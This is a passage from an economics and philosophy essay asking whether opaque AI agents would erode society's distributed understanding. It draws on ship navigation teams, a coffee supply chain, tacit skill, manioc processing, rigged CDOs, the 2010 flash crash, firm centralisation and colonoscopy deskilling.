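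Hardwig reduces this sort of work to a pattern. One scientist knows *m* and another knows *n*. A third takes the first's word for *m*, and knows that *m* implies *o*. A fourth takes the second's word for *n* and the third's for *o*, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. A fifth knows only that the fourth knows *p*. Nobody has all the evidence for *p*, but it would be strange to say that *p* is unknown, since much of science works this way. Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between two conclusions. Either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence or even fully understanding what they know, or the community knows *p* and no individual does.

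Brunnermeier's third definition is close to the second option but requires more. The fifth scientist may be entitled to rely on *p* today without knowing whether *p* would still hold if someone changed the experiment. A group that understands *p* in Brunnermeier's sense can also answer that question, at least if its members consult one another.

Hardwig's work also reveals a problem with Brunnermeier's two conditions. If only one person understands a part, it is unclear who will notice her mistakes. Hardwig thinks laypeople can expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents, and otherwise have to check one expert by asking another. An expert's bias does less harm among her peers, who can test her arguments, than among people who have to take her word. So the second condition will often require several people to understand the same part, unless mistakes are obvious from the results.

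### Why a ship's crew catches its own mistakes

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how understanding is spread across the people on the bridges of US Navy ships. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a ship's navigation team as a single system for working out where the ship is. Charles Bazerman's contribution to a *Review Symposium* (1996) on the book summarises the procedure on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. When the ship is in a harbour, up to ten people fix its position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them and report the bearings over an intercom. A recorder writes down the bearings and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. Senior members may understand everybody's job, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment.

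The teams made a surprising number of mistakes, but Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the members caught virtually all of them, so the final positions showed little sign of them. The procedure helps because the plotter always draws three lines, though two are enough to fix a position. The three lines form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it bigger.

The sailors' careers also help the team catch errors. New sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting them, so they move through the team in the same order as the information. A sailor taking a bearing may think of it as three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction, which makes an implausible one easy to notice, and because he once took bearings himself, he can guess what went wrong.

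In one case, a ship was already west of its harbour, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could sail and still be back in four hours. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance, which the ship could perhaps have reached in that time but could not have returned from. A more experienced sailor saw the mark and knew at once which question the novice had answered by mistake. A ship an hour from harbour, for example, could sail west for another hour and a half and then take two and a half hours to return.

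An economy has less protection of this kind. Hardly anyone works their way up from a coffee farm through a shipping office to a roastery, so the roaster can't diagnose the farmer's mistakes the way the plotter can diagnose a bad bearing. The coffee trade has to rely more on inspections, contracts and the threat of losing customers. Within a single trade or firm, however, many managers once did the jobs they now supervise. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody on the ships designed the match between careers and information. If so, somebody reorganising the work could remove it without realising what it did.

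### Eight decisions about coffee

With these definitions, we can say more exactly what would change if AI agents took over the coffee trade. Suppose a simple supply chain involves eight decisions, each of which one person makes and understands. AI agents first take over three of them (when to pick, which ship to use and what to charge in the shop) and later the other five. Suppose also that the agents are opaque to everyone, including the firms that use them, and that nobody else still knows enough to work out their reasons.

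| Decision | Who understands it at first | After three agents | After eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to pick | Farmer | Nobody | Nobody |
| How long to dry the beans | Mill manager | Mill manager | Nobody |
| Which lots to buy | Exporter | Exporter | Nobody |
| Which port and ship to use | Shipping clerk | Nobody | Nobody |
| How much to import | Importer | Importer | Nobody |
| How dark to roast | Roaster | Roaster | Nobody |
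| How much each shop gets | Warehouse planner | Warehouse planner | Nobody |
| What to charge | Shopkeeper | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Decisions that someone understands** | **8** | **5** | **0** |
| **People who understand the whole chain** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

There is no central understanding at any stage, as Hayekians reply, but the number of decisions that someone understands falls from eight to five and then to zero.

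In the middle stage, if customers complain that the coffee tastes burnt, the roaster can explain why and say what a lighter roast would do. If a shipment arrives mouldy, the mill manager can show that the beans were dry when they left him, and the shipping records show that the container sat for three weeks in a humid port. The investigator can find this cause without understanding the agent, and she could order the firm to avoid that port. But she doesn't know why the agent chose it. The choice may have been a mistake, or the agent may have been avoiding a strike somewhere else that would have spoiled ten shipments instead of one. She therefore can't predict what her order will do, so by Brunnermeier's first definition she doesn't understand its effects.

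His third definition, read strictly, requires every part to have someone who understands it, so five out of eight is worse than it seems. A single opaque agent stops the group from understanding any question whose answer depends on that agent's decisions. The group still understands why the coffee tastes burnt, because that doesn't depend on picking, shipping or pricing.

The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. Someone else might divide the clerk's job into ten decisions, or think that the roaster's matters more than the warehouse planner's. The fall in the count also depends on assuming that the agents are opaque. Otherwise, it could stay at eight.

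### Knowing the parts without the connections

A defender of the Hayekian reply might object that the starting figure of eight is too high. The cannery manager in the tin market knew about his half-idle machine, but he didn't know, or need to know, about the flooded mine. Perhaps people in markets have only ever understood the parts, and never how they connect. Since most of an economy's complexity lies in those connections, AI agents would then take away little understanding.

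People do understand some connections, though, mostly those with the people they deal with directly. The exporter knows roughly what the shipping clerk does and what a late delivery will mean for her. Brunnermeier calls understanding "shared" when two people's maps are similar enough for each to interpret the other's claims. For example, two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates next month, but each knows what the other means by a rise.

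A chain of eight decisions has seven links between neighbours. When agents take over the picking, the shipping and the shop price, four of those links involve an opaque agent, and only three still connect people who can explain themselves to each other. The agents make three-eighths of the decisions but affect four-sevenths of the links. If they had taken over the first three decisions instead, they would have affected only three links, so the effect depends on where the agents are in the chain as well as how many there are.

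People understand much less about what happens beyond their neighbours, and this can work out well or badly. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a case in which it went well. As a large ship was entering a harbour, an important piece of its navigational equipment failed. After some chaos, the team settled into a new division of labour that was about as good as one a designer might have planned. Some of it was deliberate, but the mental work came to be divided as it was because each person adjusted to what seemed to be the demands of his own task. Hutchins argues that the team had found the solution before any of its members knew what it was. The case closely resembles Hayek's tin market, but it was small enough for one researcher to record.

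*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* gives the example of a software developer who knows that her system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and thinks of this as a technical trade-off. Her managers know who the users are and what could make them vulnerable. Together they know enough to recognise a privacy problem, but none of them does. Prices coordinate Hayek's traders, but nothing similar brings this sort of knowledge together. By Brunnermeier's third definition, the company doesn't understand its own privacy problem, because its institutions never combine what these people know.

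Even a price only coordinates people's actions, without passing on what they know. The cannery manager economises on tin as though he knew about the flood, but to learn about it he would have to ask the dealer, who could tell him about the mine. In all three cases, people who understand the parts can later work out how they connect if they have a reason to. The sailors could learn their new arrangement once it existed. The developer and her managers could discover the privacy problem by talking, although, according to the article, colleagues may discount a developer's opinion on ethics.

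So the objection is right that distributed understanding includes little knowledge of distant connections. But people can still find out about those connections when something goes wrong, and opaque agents would remove that ability too. They can't find out everything this way. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that groups must have abilities and failings that nobody could predict from knowing their members individually. He studied the crew on a ship's bridge, and an economy contains far more people.

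### Skill that its owner cannot explain

Another problem is that the roaster can't fully explain how she knows when a batch is done. She judges by its smell, its colour and the sound of the beans cracking, and she is usually right, but when asked how she knows, she says something vague about the smell. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, made such cases famous with the remark that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He said he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance.

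Polanyi's explanation was that people know some details only by relying on them while they attend to something else. The roaster relies on many small differences in smell while she thinks about how the coffee will taste. If she concentrated on one of them, it would lose the meaning it had for her as part of the whole. Polanyi says people may be uncertain, or even entirely ignorant, of what they know in this way.

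By Brunnermeier's first definition, the roaster can still understand roasting without having to explain how she does it. She meets the definition if she takes the beans out within a few seconds of when a chemist with a complete theory of roasting would, even as conditions change, such as on a damp day, with a new variety of bean or on an unfamiliar machine.

But this complicates the comparison with AI agents. The roaster can't turn her rule into reasons that anyone could check, so it seems just as opaque as theirs. The economist Raghuram Rajan raised a similar doubt at Jackson Hole in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asking whether humans are really less prone than AI to misalignment and a lack of explainability. He added that people and the real world are "plenty complicated even today".

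Rajan's doubt is a good one. People often can't give their reasons, and their explanations of their own skills may be no better than an AI agent's account of its decisions, so the ability to give reasons doesn't separate people from machines. If distributed understanding included only what people can put into words, the coffee chain would have started well below eight.

Other people can acquire the roaster's skill, even though she can't describe it. An apprentice can work beside her for two years and learn from the mistakes she corrects. Seifert and Hutchins describe novice navigators learning this way, working out from corrected mistakes what the experts could not fully explain. Once the apprentice has learned to roast, two people understand the same part, and each can taste a batch and tell the other that it is wrong. A firm can copy an AI agent's skill far more quickly, but the copy goes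 to another machine, so no person learns anything. Two identical agents will also tend to make the same mistakes.

The difference between the roaster and the agent is therefore one of degree, and it could shrink. A famous move that AlphaGo played against Lee baffled Go players, but commentators later worked out why it was good. When people learn from a machine in this way, they understand the part themselves, and it counts towards distributed understanding again.

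Some human skills are also hard to pass on. Suppose the roaster is the last person who can roast a difficult kind of bean, and no apprentice has managed to learn how. She understands her part, so the count stays at eight, and the first of Brunnermeier's conditions holds. But if her sense of smell began to fail, nobody else in the trade could tell whether she or the beans had changed.

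## Parts of the economy that nobody understood before AI agents

In the coffee example, a person understood each of the eight decisions before any agents arrived, but in real economies people have relied for decades, and sometimes for thousands of years, on things that no one could fully explain. Opaque agents might therefore only add to a kind of ignorance that people already know how to live with. Brunnermeier answers that people can safely judge an unexplained thing by its effects if those effects are stable and the thing doesn't behave strategically. Four cases test this answer: a drug, a way of preparing food, a type of mortgage investment and a stock market crash.

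### Aspirin and manioc

Aspirin went on sale in 1899. Doctors learned what it did from clinical observation and statistics, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. According to Brunnermeier, this discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed the drug.

He thinks society understood aspirin even before anyone knew its mechanism, because learning the mechanism didn't change the answers that doctors and patients needed. A pharmacist in 1950 knew as well as one in 1980 whether two tablets would bring down a fever. He says this was enough because aspirin has the same effects year after year and doesn't "adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself", and because people had good grounds to trust the scientific institutions that tested it. He says much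 the same about electricity, which people used long before they could explain it.

Knowing the mechanism would have been useful for other purposes. It would have helped a chemist in 1950 who wanted to design a better painkiller, but nobody knew it then. Still, people with headaches suffered little harm from the 72 years in which the mechanism was unknown.

Aspirin also differs from an opaque AI agent in what people didn't understand. The doctor knew why she prescribed it, and the factory manager knew why he made it, but their decisions relied on an effect in the human body that nobody could explain. When an opaque agent chooses a port for the coffee, people don't know the reasons for the decision itself.

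Manioc, also called cassava, is a closer match. Bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them, yet they feed large populations where little else grows well. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon deal with the poison, in a chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces at length. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

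Henrich calls the procedure causally opaque because someone who follows it can't easily tell what each step is for. He imagines a mother who thinks its purpose is to remove the bitter taste. She finds that a shorter method also removes the bitterness and leaves her more time for her children. Years later, her family begins to suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning, which can paralyse the legs. She could hardly have foreseen this, because the full method works so well that she has rarely, if ever, seen anyone with the disease.

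In Henrich's account, the method developed over many generations as people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours and the useful steps survived. Nobody designed it by reasoning about poison. This is a little like training an AI system, which also keeps whatever produces good results without recording the reasons. If he is right, people successfully followed a decision rule for thousands of years without understanding why it worked.

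Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cooks were so ignorant. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, because they remove most of the cyanide, and with it the bitterness and the risk of immediate sickness. The long wait is harder to explain. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether waiting changed the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a better texture and a flavour more like sourdough, and was "costly in time, but not effort". The Tukanoans may have learned to like that taste because the bread had always been made that way, and Mercier and Morin suggest a taste test in several cultures to find out.

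Their objection is only partly right. The cooks had reasons for what they did, and some of those reasons were correct, but nobody knew that the wait removed the last of a slow poison. Scientists discovered this much later by measuring the cyanide in the root.

Manioc also shows that a stable thing isn't always safe to judge by its effects. Aspirin works on a headache within hours, whereas chronic cyanide poisoning from manioc can take years to appear, and some of the damage is hard to see. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that, in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where cassava causes a paralytic disease called konzo, children without the disease also have impaired cognition. A parent who judged the family's cooking by whether anyone fell ill would miss this impairment. Brunnermeier's answer therefore needs the further condition that the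 effects appear soon and clearly enough for someone to connect them with their cause.

In another of Henrich's cases, the opponent does adapt. Naskapi hunters in Labrador traditionally decided where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests that this helped because the cracks were in effect random, and caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters. If the hunters had understood this, they might have stopped trusting the bone and gone back to their favourite spots. Henrich considers this explanation probable but has no test of it. So an unexplained method can work even against an adaptive opponent, as long as the method itself doesn't start working against its users.

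### Mortgage products that buyers could not check

A bank that owns mortgages can bundle them and sell claims on the borrowers' payments. One common product of this kind is the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which will pay $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, the bundle should pay about $90 million. The bank sells a "senior" claim on the first $80 million and keeps the rest, so the buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in a thousand.

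The arrangement also protects the buyer from a bank that knows more than she does. If the true default rate is 15%, and only the bank knows it, the whole bundle is worth $5 million less than she thinks. But the expected value of the senior claim falls by less than $200,000, because the bank's share absorbs nearly all the extra losses. In 2005, the economist Peter DeMarzo showed, for a somewhat more general setting than this one, that a CDO is the best way for a bank to sell such assets.

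In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge (2012) showed that the protection can fail when a bank sells many CDOs at once. In their model, the bank's loans fall into classes, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, while loans in every other class default half the time. The bank knows which classes are lemons. The buyer knows only how many lemons there might be, but she can see which classes went into each product.

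In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum if defaults stay below a threshold, and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that each product contains 1,000 loans and pays unless more than 550 of them default. Without lemons, about 500 loans default, and the product fails less than once in a thousand times. If 2% of all loans are lemons and the bank spreads them at random, each product gets about 20 and still fails only about once in 200 times. But if the bank puts 100 lemons into each of a few chosen products, those products fail almost half the time, even though only a tenth of their loans are lemons. Arora and colleagues call such a group of products a booby trap.

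To find the trap, the buyer must look for a group of products that draw on the same group of classes more often than they would by chance. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group. If 200 of 10,000 classes are lemons, the number of groups to check has 425 digits. Cleverer methods exist, but Arora and colleagues assume that none of them works in a feasible time when the market is large and the bank hides the trap well. This is a conjecture, though Barak and two other researchers had already proposed an encryption system that relied on a similar one.

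Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the "lemon cost", the difference between what the products should pay when there are no lemons and what they should pay when there are as many as possible and the bank has placed them to its own advantage. The table gives their formulas for *N* classes and *M* products of *D* loans each, where *n* is the expected number of lemon classes. The figures are for 10,000 classes, 1,000 products and 1,000 loans per product. They leave out constant factors, so they are only rough.

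| What the bank sells | Buyer can rule out a trap | Buyer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | *n* | *n* |
| All-or-nothing products | *nN*/(*M*√*D*) ≈ 0.3*n* | *n*√(*N*/*M*) ≈ 3*n* |
| Senior claims on ordinary CDOs | *nN*/(*MD*) = 0.01*n* | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) = 0.1*n* |

A real buyer would have been better off buying the loans themselves than all-or-nothing products. Ordinary CDOs still protect her, but much less than they would protect a buyer who could do the calculation. Both buyers see the same public information and use the same correct model of the loans, so they differ only in computing power.

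One objection is that computers often solve problems that are hard in theory. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a post on the blog Healthy Algorithms, credits this point to Mike Trick but notes that the paper's assumption isn't about the worst cases, which may never come up in practice. The paper assumes that typical traps are hard to find. It acknowledges that a better algorithm would still reduce the damage, and it describes products that a bank could not rig this way, at least in its simple model.

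In some versions of the model, the buyer can't find the trap even after she loses money, so she can't prove that the bank rigged her products. This makes the result hard to test against history, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that banks planted such traps before 2008. Their shorter article for *Communications of the ACM* mentions an allegation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Goldman Sachs let an investor help choose the bad mortgages in a product that the investor was betting against. The buyers lost almost $1 billion. But they didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, so ordinary concealment would explain their losses without any hard mathematics.

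The bank in the model understood its own trap, so this isn't quite a case of something that nobody understood. The problem was that other people could not rely on the bank. Brunnermeier's definition of collective understanding requires institutions that can detect misconduct, and no institution could have detected it here. Real banks may have understood less than the one in the model. Earlier studies found that sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product could differ by 17%, and that one bank's valuations of different parts of a product could be inconsistent.

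### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, with markets already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly that meant selling.

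Trading volume is a poor guide to how much buyers want. If high-frequency traders, whose programs trade at very high speed, pass 10,000 contracts among themselves in a minute, the rule calls for the sale of 900 more, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's finding that in 14 seconds high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. By then, buy orders had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

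At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 was almost back where it had started. Meanwhile, the Dow Jones index had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, which, according to CNNMoney (2010), briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary savers, went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

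CME Group (2010), the company that runs the exchange, credited the recovery to the five-second pause, which gave traders time to enter new orders but can't have given anyone time to work out what had gone wrong. The market recovered long before anyone could explain the crash, which lends some support to the Hayekian reply, though the recovery did little to help savers who had sold at the bottom.

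The explanation took far longer than the crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published 151 pages of preliminary findings after 12 days and final findings on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the SEC had collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

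Even then, people disagreed about the cause. The final report traced the crash to the mutual fund's order. CME replied that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating the market, and the CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Regulators had never before said that manipulation played a part (Fortune, 2015). Menkveld and Yueshen offered a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They found evidence that the arbitrage that normally keeps prices in different markets in line had broken down, which would have left the fund selling to a much smaller group of buyers.

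Some of these explanations are compatible, since a large order could do unusual damage in a market that was already thin or manipulated. But some of the disagreement was about basic facts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders to trade immediately at whatever price was available, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of this kind.

People understood many of the parts. Someone had written the selling program, and its rule can be stated in one sentence. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Together with the other intermediaries, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. But nobody understood at the time how all these programs would interact on a day when traders were nervous. Investigators could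 work out much of it later because the records didn't change while they studied them.

### When it is safe to judge by effects

The four cases rule out the strongest version of the claim against the Hayekian reply, that every part of the economy used to have someone who understood it. Aspirin and the manioc recipe served people well for a long time, though nobody knew how aspirin worked or everything that the recipe did. Distributed understanding had gaps before AI agents, so anyone who objects that agents would create the first ones is wrong about history.

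Brunnermeier can accept this, because his argument depends on what sort of thing people fail to understand. Aspirin fits his answer well, and manioc fits it once we add that people must be able to notice the effects. His answer is also right about structured credit, but only if we apply it to the seller as well as the product. A CDO is a contract and, like an aspirin tablet, can't deceive anyone, but the bank that designs it can, and the bank can change the next design after seeing what buyers check. Even if a hundred honest products had paid in full, a buyer would learn nothing from them about a rigged one that looked the same to her.

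The flash crash is harder to place. The programs adapted to prices and to each other within seconds, so the market was hardly stable. But most of them weren't trying to mislead anybody (Sarao's alleged orders would be an exception), and none could interfere with the inquiry. Systems that only react to their surroundings are safer than systems that scheme, but their past results can still mislead. Months of orderly trading showed how the programs behaved when large orders met plenty of buyers, but gave little evidence of what would happen to a large order after buyers had withdrawn. Similarly, the shipping clerk's colleague can learn little about the effects of a strike from last year's average delivery time.

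Before anyone deployed AI agents in them, markets already contained strategic and fast-adapting things that people didn't understand well. This supports the Hayekian claim that the problem is old, but it doesn't show that the problem is harmless. The cases that went well involved a tablet and a root. The two that involved strategy or rapid adaptation were a crash and a product that, according to most accounts of the financial crisis, played a central part in it.

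AI agents needn't all be dangerous. If a coffee mill uses a fixed program to set drying times, and nobody retrains it, the manager can test it on many batches of beans and learn to trust it, much as doctors learned to trust aspirin before they knew how it worked. An agent that bargains with exporters is harder to trust through testing, because both it and the exporters' agents may change their behavior in response to the manager's checks.

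But a person who judges by results has to know which kind of thing she is dealing with. This was easy with aspirin, because a tablet has no strategy. It was much harder for buyers of CDOs. They could suppose that banks had pooled the loans more or less at random, in which case past results would have been a fair guide. Rating agencies reassured them, but as Arora and colleagues note, the agencies relied on simple simulations that weren't designed to detect anything like a booby trap. So a buyer could have believed that both of Brunnermeier's reasons for trusting aspirin applied to her investment too. To find out that they didn't, she would have needed to understand how the bank had chosen the loans, and judging by results was supposed to make that unnecessary.

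## How delegation to AI removes the people who understand the parts

Aspirin and mortgage products were exceptions in economies where people could explain much of what they did at work. Several things would have to happen for AI to make such exceptions normal. A firm would record what its employees know, then let an AI agent use the record to make decisions. The employees who used to make those decisions would get out of practice, and eventually nobody would train their replacements. A firm could stop after any of these steps, and some are much better documented than others.

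### Recording what a manager knows

Hayek thought that decisions had to stay with the people on the spot because they could not pass their knowledge to a central authority. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI makes this transfer possible. Its framework has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of its two cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. She will try harder if she expects a larger share of the profit, and her share depends on what she could earn if she fell out with head office. She could carry on alone if she owned the café and its ovens, but would leave with nothing if head office owned them.

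On the other hand, a head office that controls both cafés can coordinate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α for the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could produce without head office. They divide the profit by a standard formula, the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if head office owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Head office has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is certainly better if

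λ > 1 + 3α.

Suppose a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2). Central ownership is then better whenever λ is above 1.6, for example when coordination doubles the value of effort.

But this assumes that head office can obtain what the managers know. If each manager's knowledge stays in her head, her café is useless to others without her cooperation. Head office then can't use one café as leverage with the other's manager, and λ/6 falls to 1/6. This is less than 1/6 + α/2 for any manager who could produce something alone, so the managers should own their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

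AI weakens the argument by turning knowledge into something a firm can copy. It can read old paper records and learn from transcripts and eye-tracking data what experts do but cannot explain. It can also find patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection. These patterns are new knowledge, so nobody loses understanding when a machine finds them.

Head office also has to be able to use all this information. If it can handle only *K* out of *N* cafés at once, and the cafés are alike, central ownership is certainly better when

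λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 0.2, this gives the following thresholds.

| Cafés that head office can handle | Central ownership is certainly better if λ is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If coordination doubles the value of effort, head office must be able to handle 61 of the 100 cafés. An AI system could manage that, but a few people with spreadsheets might not.

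Firms began doing this long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that the four largest US retailers' combined market share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise can't be due to recent AI, so it supports only their broader claim that information technology favours large, centralised firms.

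Centralisation doesn't by itself remove distributed understanding. Mrs. Fields took decisions away from hundreds of managers and gave them to an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written down. Somebody at headquarters could presumably still say why a shop should bake at three o'clock. If the same knowledge is in the weights of a neural network, the numbers it learned in training, headquarters may be unable to say why either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count both as ways of codifying knowledge, although people can read only the written rules.

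They also discuss what could keep decisions decentralised:

- People may remain better than machines at some things, such as reading a face, judging rare cases or serving unusual tastes.
- Messages may travel too slowly for a distant controller. A signal can take about 20 minutes just to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself.
- AI agents can't foresee everything either, so they may need authority to act separately when something unexpected happens.
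- Laws and preferences may keep people in charge, as with licensed pilots and human judges.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's advantages over AI to shrink as it improves. Slow communication and unexpected events are reasons to have many separate decision-makers, but all of the decision-makers could be machines. A trading program that runs beside an exchange to save milliseconds is "on the spot" in Hayek's sense, and there may be no one who understands how it works. The economy could therefore stay decentralised without people who understand its parts.

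### Knowledge that nobody can collect in advance

Critics of central planning reply that head office can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among its opponents, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979, although the company's research had repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Customers couldn't have told a planner they wanted one, because putting it on sale helped create the demand. Acemoglu (2023) likewise reads Hayek as saying that markets discover new information, or even produce it. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, adds that central planning eliminates entrepreneurs, and that AI can't recreate what they do.

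This is a good argument against replacing markets with a planner, however much data the planner has. It is a weaker argument against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction of larger, more centralised firms, because such firms still sell to customers who can refuse to buy. A chain with 10,000 shops, for example, can try an odd new cake in fifty of them and learn whether customers will buy it, information that no database contained.

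The argument also doesn't show that the entrepreneur has to be human. If an AI agent bets on an unlikely product and it sells, the sale creates new knowledge just as Morita's did, but perhaps no person knows why the agent expected it to sell. The Cosmos Institute denies that AI could replace human judgement here. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower, and argues that her sensitivity comes from her years in the community and her own reputation being at stake. But it concedes that self-driving cars have mastered a skill Polanyi thought no theory could replace, so a list of things AI can't yet do is weak support for this view.

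The bank manager is a better example of how records can leave things out. Somebody has to choose what to record about her meetings. The bank might keep the transcript and the borrower's accounts, but not the handshake or the pauses. The manager can notice when the system misses something, but after she leaves, the bank may not know that anything is missing.

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, thinks AI agents will move Hayek's problem into the relationship between a person and her agent. She studied this in electricity markets with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. In her example, a household's agent buys power overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. The family wakes up to a warm house and a lower bill, and wonders what the agent did and why.

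Some of what the family used to know is now stored as settings, such as the time by which the car must be ready. The agent infers some of the rest. Some emerges only when the agent does something unwelcome, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. In a reply to a reader of Knowledge Problem, Kiesling admits she had been overstating this difficulty, since people can set rough limits and then correct the agent by trial and error.

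Trial and error should work well for the family, who will know by morning whether the car is charged. But they learn more about what they want than about why the agent acts as it does. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, Kiesling's post on Knowledge Problem, describes prices and profits as feedback that entrepreneurs learn from. If the agent does the trading, it receives much of that feedback.

### No longer deciding and no longer understanding

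People still understand a decision for a while after they stop making it. On the day an exporter hands its bookings to an AI agent, the shipping clerk knows as much about ports as she did the day before. If she can see what the agent books, she can question a strange choice and take over if the agent fails. Even if the agent is opaque, she could work out many of its likely reasons.

Conversely, the clerk may keep her job title and approve every booking with a click, years after she lost any sense of which bookings are sensible. Brunnermeier says something similar of traders' supervisors, who approve blindly when they have to authorise an action that nobody can explain. Counting the decisions that have a human's name on them would therefore measure distributed understanding poorly, because it would include a clerk who approves bookings without understanding them and miss one who understands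 them but only watches.

Delegating decisions to AI removes understanding only once the people who used to make those decisions forget what they knew or leave. This may take decades if a clerk stays interested in shipping, or much less time if the skill needs constant practice.

### What happens to experts who get help

The best measurements of this come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off at random according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it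 in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

AI may not have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more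 for cancer risk, stayed about the same.

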